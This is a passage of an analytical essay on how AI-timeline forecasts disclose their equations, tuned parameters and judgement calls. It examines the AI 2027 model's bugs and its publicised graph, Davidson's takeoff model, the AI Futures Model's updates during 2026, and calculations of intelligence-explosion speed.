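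The forecasters replied that they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. They now rely mainly on an argument that METR had also made. An AI that can do every task people can do, however long the task takes them, has an infinite time horizon. A time horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so if anyone builds such an AI, growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

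This is a good argument that the curve bends eventually, but it doesn't establish when the bend starts or how sharp it is, and a forecast for 2027 depends on both. Lifland tried to estimate the sharpness from his own experience of coding, without first working out what his answers implied for the model. Comparing hours with weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, while comparing weeks with years implied 30%. By his own account, a single 10% rate is too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones. He looked for a better equation that was equally simple, didn't find one, and kept the existing one for the later AI Futures Model.

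titotal also objected that every superexponential run used exactly 10%, although this number sets the time limit. At 5% the limit would be 90 months, and at 15% it would be 30. Lifland let the rate vary in the May update, which moved the median by only a month. That doesn't make the rate unimportant, because faster and slower rates pull the median in opposite directions while widening the range. Every run also started from exactly 15 minutes. The authors considered it plausible to add uncertainty there but expected little effect, and the arithmetic above supports them.

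### Differences between the write-up and the code

One of titotal's criticisms is that readers could misunderstand the label "exponential", because even the runs with that label sped up over time. This happened because the model adds AI's help with research to every curve. The authors agreed that the label could be confusing and added a qualifier.

A more serious criticism is that the simulation never used the write-up's curve fit for RE-Bench. The write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and concluded that AI would match the best humans in 2026. But the simulation drew the date from ranges the forecasters had chosen themselves, September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. titotal first said the write-up hid this, then apologised because a table did list the ranges. The authors replied that two forecasters with different ranges couldn't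 both be using the fit directly. They still added a sentence saying that the fit had only informed the dates, and they dropped RE-Bench from their next model.

The fit depended on a guess about the highest possible score. Lifland and Jurkovic put this ceiling at about 2.0 and wrote that changing it made little difference. titotal noted that they had tried only values from 1.75 to 2.25, all above 1.5, the score they counted as matching the best humans. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach that score. Lifland and Jurkovic defended guessing the ceiling because METR had published estimates of the best achievable scores, and clarified that their remark about changing it applied only within the range they had tried. But they had calculated in their write-up that METR's estimates average 1.67, which is below that range.

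titotal's most consequential finding came from running the model backwards. For 2022, it implied that AI's help multiplied the speed of research by about 0.6, so that researchers would have worked faster without it. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. The authors traced the problem to a bug in the step that raises the multiplier from 1.1 to 8.5. Lifland had meant the code to interpolate the extra speed, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 halfway. The code interpolated the whole multiplier instead and gave 3.06. Fixing the bug moved the median 9 months later.

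With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve also matched METR's past data much better, while the exponential curve matched the earliest points worse. The authors attribute the good match largely to luck, because they hadn't tested the model on past years before publishing it. They say such a test would have revealed the bug.

### Other curves that fit the same data

METR's chart had only 11 data points at the time. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three parameters. One was the AI 2027 superexponential, leaving out AI's help with research, and the other was a milder curve of titotal's own. Both fitted the data about equally well, but for 2030 the first predicted an infinite time horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

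titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and read off when they would cross Jurkovic's and Lifland's thresholds.

| Curve | Crosses 1.5 months | Crosses 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 superexponential, with AI's help | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Constant doublings at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| titotal's milder superexponential | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
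| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorses none of them, and some fit only if the forecaster leaves out the early points. The two fastest now look wrong, since AI was still mainly assisting Anthropic's researchers in the autumn of 2026. But when titotal drew the curves, the data couldn't rule out any of the six.

The forecasters liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have fit on their own blog. They don't treat past data as strong evidence for or against superexponential growth and rely on the conceptual arguments instead. This is defensible, but it makes the curve an assumption. Readers who see a graph of the curve running through METR's points may take it for an estimate fitted to the data.

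### The publicised graph

The AI 2027 website did show such a graph, with a caption saying that each doubling gets 15% easier, although the model used 10%. The graph put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the early systems GPT-2 and GPT-3. The curve didn't come from the model, and Lifland told titotal that it was meant to give a rough sense of the model. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, later added new AI systems to versions of the graph and presented their match with the curve as support for the forecast, though Kokotajlo warned that it was far too early to call.

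The authors apologised and agreed that they should have plotted a real run of the model or labelled the curve clearly. They also found a bug in the drawing code, which had applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's logarithm instead of doublings of the horizon itself. They still consider the mistake less important than titotal does, because the published curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the scenario does. New results would therefore have looked like stronger support if they had plotted such a run. They may be right about the direction of the effect, but they admit that they gave it little thought at the time. Comparing new results with the published curve was a very weak test of the model.

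### How far the date moved

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, mostly in response to another critic, Peter Johnson. The time-horizon method's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the benchmarks-and-gaps method's median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. A better treatment of diminishing returns in research changed the time-horizon method's median by 13 months, more than any other single revision.

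Letting superexponential growth begin later made the median another 5 months later. This growth now starts immediately in only 25% of runs, but by titotal's count it starts at some point in about 90%. titotal saw no justification for the later start. Lifland's reason is that the arguments for superexponential growth are stronger at long horizons. The superexponential curve became much more common in the model, but the median still moved later because the date depends heavily on when the acceleration starts.

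After the bug fix, the time-horizon method with Lifland's inputs gave a median of November 2029. The model's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors paid titotal and Johnson $500 each under a bounty they had advertised for critics.

In April 2025, the original median was 28 months away and the corrected one was 55 months away. The wait almost doubled, mainly because of changes to equations and code, and hardly any of the shift came from new measurements of AI. The authors call the shift substantial but normal in a young field, and the new median falls well inside the original 80% range of October 2025 to 2039. The median was the least stable part of the forecast, so readers who remembered only "2027" missed the more stable range.

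### Whether to publish a flawed model

titotal doesn't object to rough models as exercises, but had seen people base life decisions on this one. A casual reader who sees the graphs, appendices and code may assume that the forecast is a well-founded extrapolation from evidence, and in titotal's view it isn't. titotal also argues that adding parameters makes a model worse when the data can't support them. titotal declined to offer a rival forecast, which would probably be just as shaky, and recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

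AI Futures Project replied that people can't avoid forecasting. Lifland's example is law school, which is expensive at first and pays off over a career. Someone who enrols without thinking about AI is implicitly betting that it won't transform the world soon. People also can't plan from "extreme uncertainty" alone, because spreading the probability evenly over the next thousand years leads to very different plans from giving some weight to the short timelines of people at AI companies. AI Futures Project therefore thinks that judgement plus a flawed model is better than judgement alone, and that publishing the model lets other people improve it.

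The episode supports the authors' case for publishing and titotal's criticism of the presentation. titotal could find a 9-month error only because the code was public. But *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, as first posted on the Alignment Forum, had no prominent warning that the forecast relied heavily on intuition. The authors added one to their website in December 2025, eight months after publication. They point out that they had called the scenario a best guess, and that the write-up opened with several forecasters' differing results. Those results show that inputs matter, but all the forecasters used the authors' framework, so comparing their results couldn't show how much the equations mattered.

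### Davidson's takeoff model

The structure of an older model also produced results that nobody had argued for. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) examines how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. Davidson measures progress in *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. His best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

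He reports the answer at each stage of the modelling, so readers can see how much each part of the structure matters. If effective compute grows about threefold a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes 8 years. A more careful treatment of human investment raised this to 12 years, and including AI's contribution to research and the economy cut it to 5. When he replaced his best guesses with random draws, the median was 3 years. He also lists the main assumptions, one of which is that enough computing power would have produced human-level AI even with the ideas of 2020.

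One assumption was much harder to see. Users of the model enter the effective compute needed for 100% automation and the gap between that and the requirement for 20%. Epoch AI's code then calculates the requirements for 10%, 5% and so on, spacing them further apart when the gap is wider. A critic who read the code raised the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ operations while keeping the requirement for 20% at 10³². The requirement for 5% fell to about a twelfth of its old value.

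In the model, investors rush into AI once it can automate 6% of tasks. The critic's change made this happen about 2.5 years earlier. Someone who decided that the hardest tasks are harder than they had thought would therefore have to expect the investment boom sooner, even if their view of easy tasks hadn't changed.

The critic rewrote the code so that the lower requirements depended only on the one for 20%. With the same change of inputs, the early milestones then stayed where they were, and the move from 20% to 100% took 11 years instead of 8.6. As a reason for the original version, Davidson suggested that if tasks are close together in difficulty above the 20% mark, they are probably close together below it too. The critic claimed only that users of the original were making this assumption without knowing it, not that the new version was right.

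Davidson also concluded that, for a given difficulty of building human-level AI, a slower takeoff means it arrives earlier. This is because, in the model, a wider gap makes 20% automation easier to reach, and partial automation then speeds up research. In his summary of the report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he offered such takeaways even to readers who reject his framework.

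The critic found that Davidson's conclusion can reverse when other inputs change at the same time. If takeoff is slow because many tasks are hard to hand over to AI, the same obstacles would probably make it harder for AI to replace human researchers. When the critic widened the gap, made AI a poorer substitute for people in research and removed one other option, human-level AI arrived later in the model. Davidson's conclusion holds if only the gap changes, but the real causes of a slow takeoff may change other inputs too.

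A model's inputs can still matter as much as its structure. AI Futures Project says that some key estimates in Davidson's model were far off, and that correcting them moves the model's median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

### What to disclose about the equation

A forecaster should write out the curve's equation, describe what it does at extreme values, and give the reason for choosing it. If the reason is that the curve fits past data, the forecaster should show how well it and other curves fit. If the reason is conceptual, as it was for AI 2027, the forecaster should say so next to any graph that shows the curve alongside data.

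The report should also name the rival equations the forecaster tried and give the output under each. A blended median isn't enough, because a reader who rejects one curve can't remove it from the blend. Lifland and Jurkovic stated the weights they gave their three curve shapes, and the May update added graphs of the model with and without superexponential growth. Running each equation over past years is also useful, as the bug in the research multiplier showed.

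For Lifland's version of the time-horizon method, a short disclosure could have read like this:

> We assume that each doubling of the time horizon may take 10% less time than the one before, because long tasks seem to have more skills in common than short ones. Past data don't favour this curve over several others. Before we allow for AI's help with research, this curve reaches our 10-year threshold in 37 months, compared with 73 months if every doubling takes the same time and 168 months if each takes 10% longer than the one before. We give the three curves probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, respectively.

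With those few lines, a reader who found the shrinking doublings implausible could have started from 73 months without opening the code.

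## Disclosing chosen and tuned parameters

Readers usually see a model's parameter values in a list or as sliders on a website, where a careful estimate and a guess look alike. A forecaster therefore has to say where each value came from.

### Where the values come from

Some parameters are measurements, such as the annualised company revenue (last month's revenue times 12) that a forecaster starts from when extrapolating AI revenue. Others are fitted estimates. For example, AI Futures Project found that the leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

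Where data are scarce, forecasters ask experts or rely on their own judgement. The AI Futures Model uses 12 survey answers to estimate how much better top researchers are than others at choosing and interpreting experiments (*research taste*), and its developers warn readers not to trust those answers much. The developers used their own judgement to set the length of task that AI must be able to handle before it can replace a company's programmers. Both values are assumptions, but outsiders can only agree or disagree with the second, because it has no sample or survey questions to criticise.

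A *tuned parameter* gets its value from the model's own output. The modeller picks a result that the model should reproduce and adjusts the parameter until it does. The AI Futures Model tracks AI ability as effective compute and converts it into points on Epoch's index with a formula of the form

index = a + b × log(effective compute)

In August 2026 the developers put the real index at 161, rising by 15 points a year, and chose a and b so that the model matched both figures. Because a and b can be adjusted to match any two such figures, the match is no evidence that the model is right. The developers could also have made it match an index of 140 rising by 5 points a year. Only figures they didn't use, such as the index a year later, can test the model.

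Fitting and tuning both adjust parameters to match data. A line fitted to 26 points misses most of them, and the size of the misses shows how well the line matches the data. When a model is tuned to match one or two chosen values, there are no misses to judge it by.

### Different values, same answer

Many combinations of parameters can produce the same result. In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster wants a model to give a wait of 28 months, perhaps because respected colleagues expect that. The current time horizon is 16 hours, and the forecaster can adjust both the threshold and the doubling time.

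| Threshold | Doubling time that gives 28 months | Wait for a 100-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 500 hours | 5.6 months | 15 months |
| 2,000 hours | 4.0 months | 11 months |
| 8,000 hours | 3.1 months | 8 months |

All three versions give 28 months, so the target can't show which is right. They give different dates for when the horizon will reach 100 hours, and a forecaster who publishes only the middle row hides that difference.

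The same thing happened in the AI Futures Model when a developer was answering a user's question. Making each doubling of the time horizon only 1% easier than the one before gave full automation of coding in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. Leaving that setting alone and instead raising the present doubling time to 9.5 months gave December 2039 and February 2044. A reader who saw only the dates could not tell whether the forecast assumed almost no built-in acceleration or slow progress today.

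Tuning can also happen by hand, when a forecaster runs the model, finds the forecast date implausible, revises a few guesses and runs it again. Each new guess may be defensible, but the output now partly reflects the forecaster's initial opinion. Forecasters should therefore report whether they set the values before or after seeing the results.

### Parameters of the AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model in December 2025 to replace the AI 2027 timelines model. Its first milestone is the *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In outline, the original version works in four steps:

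1. Project the leading company's computing power and staff.
2. Convert METR's trend in time horizons from calendar time to effective compute, and extend it to the horizon that an Automated Coder would need. This gives the effective compute required for the milestone.
3. Draw an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do, so that AI can do all of them at the level found in step 2. Adjust the curve until the model reproduces the developers' estimate of how much AI helps with coding today.
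4. Combine coding labour, computing power for experiments and research taste into a rate of software progress. This raises effective compute, which feeds back into step 3.

Step 3 tunes the curve to a target that is a judgement. At launch, the developers estimated that AI helped as much as having 1.8 times as many programmers. Their website listed 1.6 because nobody had updated the text after a last-minute change, and a reader used 1.6 in a calculation before anyone noticed. Forecasters can avoid such mismatches by generating the published parameter list from the code.

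Kokotajlo and Lifland each chose their own values, and Brendan Halstead added a third set in August. The developers say that only some of the values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed most visibly about the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need. Kokotajlo's median was 3 years of working time and Lifland's was about 125 years, roughly 40 times as long. A user who sees one default value on a slider can't tell that its developers disagree this much.

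The developers published a sensitivity analysis and used it to pick the five main sliders on the website. The date of the Automated Coder depends most on the present doubling time, the required horizon, and how much easier or harder each doubling gets. The time from there to superintelligence depends heavily on how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. Another influential input is how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour, which has a 90% interval of 2 to 201 times.

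Changing one parameter at a time can mislead, because the effect of each depends on the others. With Kokotajlo's December values, the model's date for the Automated Coder was 2029. When he replaced the shrinking doubling times with a constant one, the date moved to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about 4 months, the date moved to 2030. He doubted that he should have kept the required horizon fixed in these tests, since changing the shape of the trend may also require changing what a given horizon means. Forecasters should report which parameters they changed together in a sensitivity analysis and which they kept fixed.

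### The revision of April 2026

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, three months after the launch, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut the present doubling time from a median of 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. They gave three reasons: METR's version 1.1 showed a faster trend than version 1.0, new models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024, and they had looked again at the older data.

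The first reason may explain most of the cut. Costa's conversion between the two versions equates a doubling time of 5.5 months on the old test with about 4.6 months on the new one, with no change in the AI systems. The comparison is rough, since the conversion is uncertain and the 5.5 months was partly a judgement. But the authors didn't say how much each reason contributed, so readers could easily take the whole cut as new information about AI progress.

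Kokotajlo also cut the horizon required for an Automated Coder from 3 years to 1, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant 4 months per doubling, this brings the milestone forward by about 6 months. He stated his reason, so readers can see that the new value is a personal judgement. But it is hard to check, because Opus 4.6 hadn't replaced any company's programmers and so provided no direct evidence of what horizon that would take.

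The forecast's data included Opus 4.6's time horizon, and the model also helped justify the shorter doubling time and led Kokotajlo to lower the threshold. METR's estimate of that horizon was very uncertain, and if people had overrated the model, several inputs would be wrong in the same direction, though the three changes may reflect separate lessons. A parameter list should record when inputs depend on the same evidence, just as a list of data should.

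The update moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The authors listed the changes responsible but not how far each one shifted the medians. They could have changed the inputs one at a time, in a stated order, and reported the medians after each step. The shift attributed to each input would depend on the order, but readers could have separated the effect of new test results from that of a changed opinion.

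### New anchors in August 2026

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or even whether any finite horizon is enough. They added two other ways to estimate the effective compute required for the milestone. One extrapolates AI company revenue to a level they guess would correspond to an Automated Coder. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

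They explain the uplift method with a simple model that has only three parameters. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the model assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate:

wait = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The useful part of the uplift, which is the amount above 1, must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and 21 months from August 2026 is May 2028.

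All three values are judgements, with varying support:

- For the present uplift, Kokotajlo weighed a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, against an Anthropic staff survey that averaged 4. He also used a private estimate of 1.7 for AI research work as a whole.
- The doubling time started from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. This implies a doubling time of about 2 months. The authors raised it to about 3.5 because the later survey was about Mythos, which was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then went up to 5, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher who felt that growth was slower.
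- The full model gives a required uplift of 32. The authors lowered it to 20 because the full model doesn't allow for AI doing coding tasks less efficiently than people do.

The surveys give weak support for a growth rate. The 1.25 is a median among people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean from a later survey. Some of the rise could come from the change in respondents or in the type of average. The authors note that staff probably overestimate their uplift, and that this distorts the growth rate only if the bias has been increasing.

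The formula shows how much each judgement affects the result. Each row of the table changes one of Kokotajlo's values to another figure that the authors mention.

| Change | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

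The present uplift affects this forecast most, and a company could in principle measure it. Good experiments inside AI companies would improve the forecast more than further argument about the required uplift.

In the full model, the uplift method also changes what the developers tune. They still adjust the automation curve to match the present uplift, but now also to match the present doubling time. They then read off the effective compute at which AI alone could replace the programmers. The model's present uplift and its growth are therefore inputs, so their agreement with the developers' estimates isn't evidence for the model.

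The revenue method contains a similar judgement. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the authors expected a slowdown and assumed a current rate of 5 to 7 times a year. A hundredfold rise takes 24 months at the observed rate and 28 to 34 months at the assumed rate, which may well be the better forecast.

### Agreement between the methods

All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which surprised the authors and made them somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo called the answers independent and wrote that he had guessed the parameters without working out what they implied. The methods do use different evidence and could have disagreed by many years.

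However, all three methods use the same projections of computing power and the same equations for software progress, so an error in either would move the three dates together. One person also chose the inputs to all three, with plenty of room to choose differently. AI Futures Project conceded in a footnote that the authors might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift values. The agreement between Lifland's methods is therefore weaker evidence than the agreement between Kokotajlo's, and readers know this only because of the footnote.

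Kokotajlo added a fourth comparison, based on how fast events were moving relative to the AI 2027 scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. He saw this as another convergence, but the authors' estimate of the pace was 70% to 90%, so the early-2028 date depends on a value outside their range. He moved his forecast by only a month in response to this comparison.

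The August update also changed other parameters, including how quickly AI's research taste improves. Lifland raised his value from 2.1 to 2.3, based on an evaluation that P-Zero Research hadn't yet published. Halstead used 2.69, and Kokotajlo kept his existing 3. Readers could see how much each author's value had changed, but they couldn't yet check the evidence.

### Returns to research effort

An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI speeds up its own development so much that years of progress take months or less. Many forecasts of one depend on a parameter called the *returns to research effort*, or r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in quality when total research effort doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research and that doubling the quality of the software also doubles the amount of research AI can do. Each doubling in quality then takes as long as the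 one before if r is 1, less time if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use r in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September paper for policymakers. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper cites work by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else held research back, according to the paper, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years.

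A reader could easily think that the 1.5 years follows from the 1.2 to 1.9, but the calculation in the supplement needs other inputs. It starts from the equation

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. λ describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The ratio λ/β is r. Under full automation, Chan and colleagues assume that E is proportional to A. The growth rate of A, g, is then proportional to A^(λ−β).

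It follows that g itself grows at λ − β times the rate of A, which is (λ − β)g. Since β = λ/r,

dg/dt = λ(1 − 1/r)g²

Solving this from a starting growth rate g₀ gives

1/g₀ − 1/g = λ(1 − 1/r)t

When g has risen tenfold, the left side is 0.9/g₀, so the time needed is

t = 0.9 / (λ(1 − 1/r)g₀)

The formula requires values for λ and g₀ as well as r. If λ is 1 and g₀ is 1 per year (which by itself would double A about every 8 months), a tenfold rise takes 5.4 years at r = 1.2 and 1.9 years at r = 1.9. Both times are longer than the paper's 1.5 years, although the values of r are the same.

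### The other inputs to the 1.5 years

Chan and colleagues average the three subfields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on an estimate of how fast software is currently reducing the computing power needed for training. Each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to 9. Those 9 doublings take about 17 months.

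The table repeats their calculation with other inputs.

| r | λ | First doubling | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1.40 | 4.5 months | 17 months |
| 1.2 | 1.40 | 4.5 months | 27 months |
| 1.9 | 1.40 | 4.5 months | 11 months |
| 1.39 | 1 | 4.5 months | 23 months |
| 1.39 | 0.5 | 4.5 months | 44 months |
| 1.39 | 1.40 | 1 month | 4 months |
| 1 or less | Any | Any | Never |

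The 1.5 years is thus the result for an average r, and at the lower end of the quoted range the wait is more than two years. The uncertainty about r is wider than that range. The 90% credible intervals for the three subfields, given in a note, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of them include values below 1, for which progress slows down instead of speeding up.

A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Yet the paper's main text warns that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work, which would put λ below 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the same equation and treats 1 as the upper limit for λ. The value of 1.40 may reflect how hard it is to estimate λ from the number of people who publish in a field. Setting λ to 1 and leaving r unchanged lengthens the 17 months to 23.

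The first doubling of 4.5 months may err in the other direction. Chan and colleagues expect full automation to provide the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, but they start the calculation at today's pace, as if this workforce made no immediate difference. But the 4.5 months comes from a time when computing power was growing quickly, which may explain part of the apparent software progress. The supplement discusses this as a source of upward bias in r, along with reasons r could be too low, such as neglecting improvements made after the main training stage.

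The supplement contains nearly everything a reader needs to redo the calculation, so its weak points are easy to find. The main text discloses less. It could have given the result as "about 1.5 years with average estimates, and roughly 1 to 2 years across the three fields' central values of r", and mentioned the assumed 4.5 months in the same sentence.

### Forethought's toy model

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) covers the same mechanism with clearer labels. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote it, also co-wrote the Chan paper, so the two are not independent. The 2025 paper introduces the mechanism under a heading that labels it a toy model, and lists four simplifications before giving any numbers. For example, it assumes that all AI progress consists of writing papers and that every AI researcher writes them at the same speed.

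The toy model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. The same hardware can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after it 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes 1.5 months, and progress speeds up. Forethought labels the numbers of papers as illustrative in a caption and says when it moves from the toy model to real estimates of r, so readers are unlikely to mistake the numbers for measurements.

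The dates outside the toy model depend on a different choice, which is how fast software doubles when full automation arrives. Forethought asks readers to imagine a doubling time of one month, and repeats this assumption under the graph. It estimated that doubling took about 6 months at the time of writing, splitting the difference between 8 months for training efficiency and 4 for running costs, and guessed that the extra AI labour would cut this to a month or two. The report's summary says that dramatically more advanced AI could follow "within months" but doesn't mention this guess.

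Early on, the starting pace can matter more than r. With r at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, Forethought's software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year, even though each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. With Chan and colleagues' r of 1.39 and first doubling of 4.5 months, software improves about 13-fold in a year. A forecaster who reports only whether r is above or below 1 tells readers whether progress will accelerate, but not how much to expect by a given date.

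The symbol r also needs a definition, because papers use it for different quantities. Ord uses it for 1 + λ − β, the power to which A is raised once AI does all the research. His r exceeds 1 in the same cases as Chan and colleagues' r, and with their averages both happen to equal 1.39. But if λ were 0.6 and β were 0.3, r would be 2 in Chan and colleagues' notation and 1.3 in Ord's.

Ord also argues that whether modeled growth becomes infinite depends mostly on the assumed equation. When the rate of progress is a power of A, any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite at a finite date. If the rate is A × log(A) instead, growth is still faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Historical estimates of r can't be used to determine which equation holds, because researchers calculate r by assuming the first one.

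Chan and colleagues' calculation also omits what Ord calls the *generation time*, the time it takes for an improved AI to start improving the next one. This implicitly sets it to zero. But the third doubling would take 2.6 months and the ninth about 16 days, while training runs can currently take 3 months or more. Chan and colleagues discuss this obstacle and suggest ways around it, such as improving a trained model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch, but they don't include a delay in the formula. When AI Futures Project added training time to its own model in August, very fast takeoffs became less likely. A disclosure should include parameters like this one, which a calculation sets implicitly by leaving them out.

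### A filled-in parameter table

The table below discloses seven of the parameters discussed above. Each effect comes from changing one value while holding the others fixed. The effects in the first two rows assume a constant doubling time, so they are only approximate for the full AI Futures Model. Forecasters may be most reluctant to fill in the column of alternatives, since it includes values they tried and dropped, but it is the best protection against unrecorded tuning.

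| Parameter | Value | Kind | Source | Range | Tuning target | Alternatives | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present doubling time of the time horizon | 4 months | Author's judgement, informed by a fit | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | 4 to 4.5 months between authors | None stated | 5.5 months, used until April | 5.5 months makes the wait 38% longer |
| Horizon needed for an Automated Coder | 1 year | Author's judgement | Kokotajlo, after seeing Opus 4.6 | Up to about 125 years (Lifland, December 2025) | None stated | 3 years, used until April | 3 years adds about 6 months |
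| Present coding uplift | 2 | Author's judgement | Kokotajlo, from surveys, a METR study and a private estimate | 1.04 to 4 in the evidence | None stated | 1.2 and 4 | 33 and 13 months instead of 21 |
| Coding automation curve | Calculated by the code | Tuned | AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Depends on the targets | Present uplift and its doubling time | Time-horizon and revenue anchors | Similar dates, according to the authors |
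| Returns to research effort, r | 1.39 | Fitted, then averaged | Chan and colleagues, from Ho and Whitfill | 1.2 to 1.9 between fields; 90% intervals span 0.38 to 3.21 | None | 1.2 and 1.9 | 27 and 11 months instead of 17; never if r is 1 or less |
| Returns to more researchers, λ | 1.40 | Fitted, then averaged | Chan and colleagues, from Ho and Whitfill | None given | None | 1 | 23 months instead of 17 |
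| First doubling after full automation | 4.5 months | Assumption, taken from an estimate of today's pace | Chan and colleagues | None given | None | 1 month, as in Forethought | 4 months instead of 17 |

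## Reporting what the model returns

A date from a forecasting model is conditional on the model's data, its equations and the parameter values that someone entered. If all of these are right, AI reaches the milestone in, say, March 2029. Drawing the parameters at random gives a spread of dates instead of a single date, but the spread is still conditional on the equations. Every run uses the same ones, so the spread leaves out the chance that they are wrong.

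A forecaster who wants to state a belief has to put that chance back in:

P(by 2027) = P(by 2027 | model right) × P(model right) + P(by 2027 | model wrong) × P(model wrong)

The upright bar means "given". Suppose a model gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The forecaster thinks the model has a 60% chance of being roughly right, and would give the milestone only a 10% chance of arriving by then if the model is wrong. The forecaster's own probability is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 34%. The model's median arrival date is the end of 2027, and the forecaster's is later. Both medians are correct, but a reader who sees only one needs to know whose it is.

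### Lifland's two sets of medians

In April 2025, the two methods of the AI 2027 timelines model gave Lifland medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, while his own median was 2030. He later explained that he had given some weight to the possibility that the model might be flawed, through a poor framework or missing factors that mattered, and some to other models and rules of thumb, which on the whole pointed to later dates. For AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, the two results moved his median only from 2032 to 2031, although early versions of the model had already influenced the 2032 estimate.

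The adjustment doesn't always make the date later. In January 2026, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the output of the new AI Futures Model, but his median for the expert-beating AI was a year and a half earlier than the output. He thought the model's takeoff was too slow because it left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. A reader who added 18 months to both of the model's dates would roughly match his median for the Automated Coder but overshoot his median for the expert-beating AI by about three years.

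For each milestone, forecasters should separately report the model's output, their own judgement and why the two differ. If they publish only the judgement, readers who distrust the model may correct for a problem that the forecaster has already corrected for.

### The update of November 2026

Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. They focused on the *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR), which arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A later milestone, *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI), is an AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

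The AI-caused acceleration of 1.7 comes from METR's twofold pace and its 80% share for AI. The calculation was probably 2 to the power 0.8, which treats the causes as multipliers, with AI contributing a factor of 1.74 and everything else 1.15. But starting from METR's fitted 1.9 and attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI gives 1.72. Both results round to 1.7, so readers need the formula to tell which method was used.

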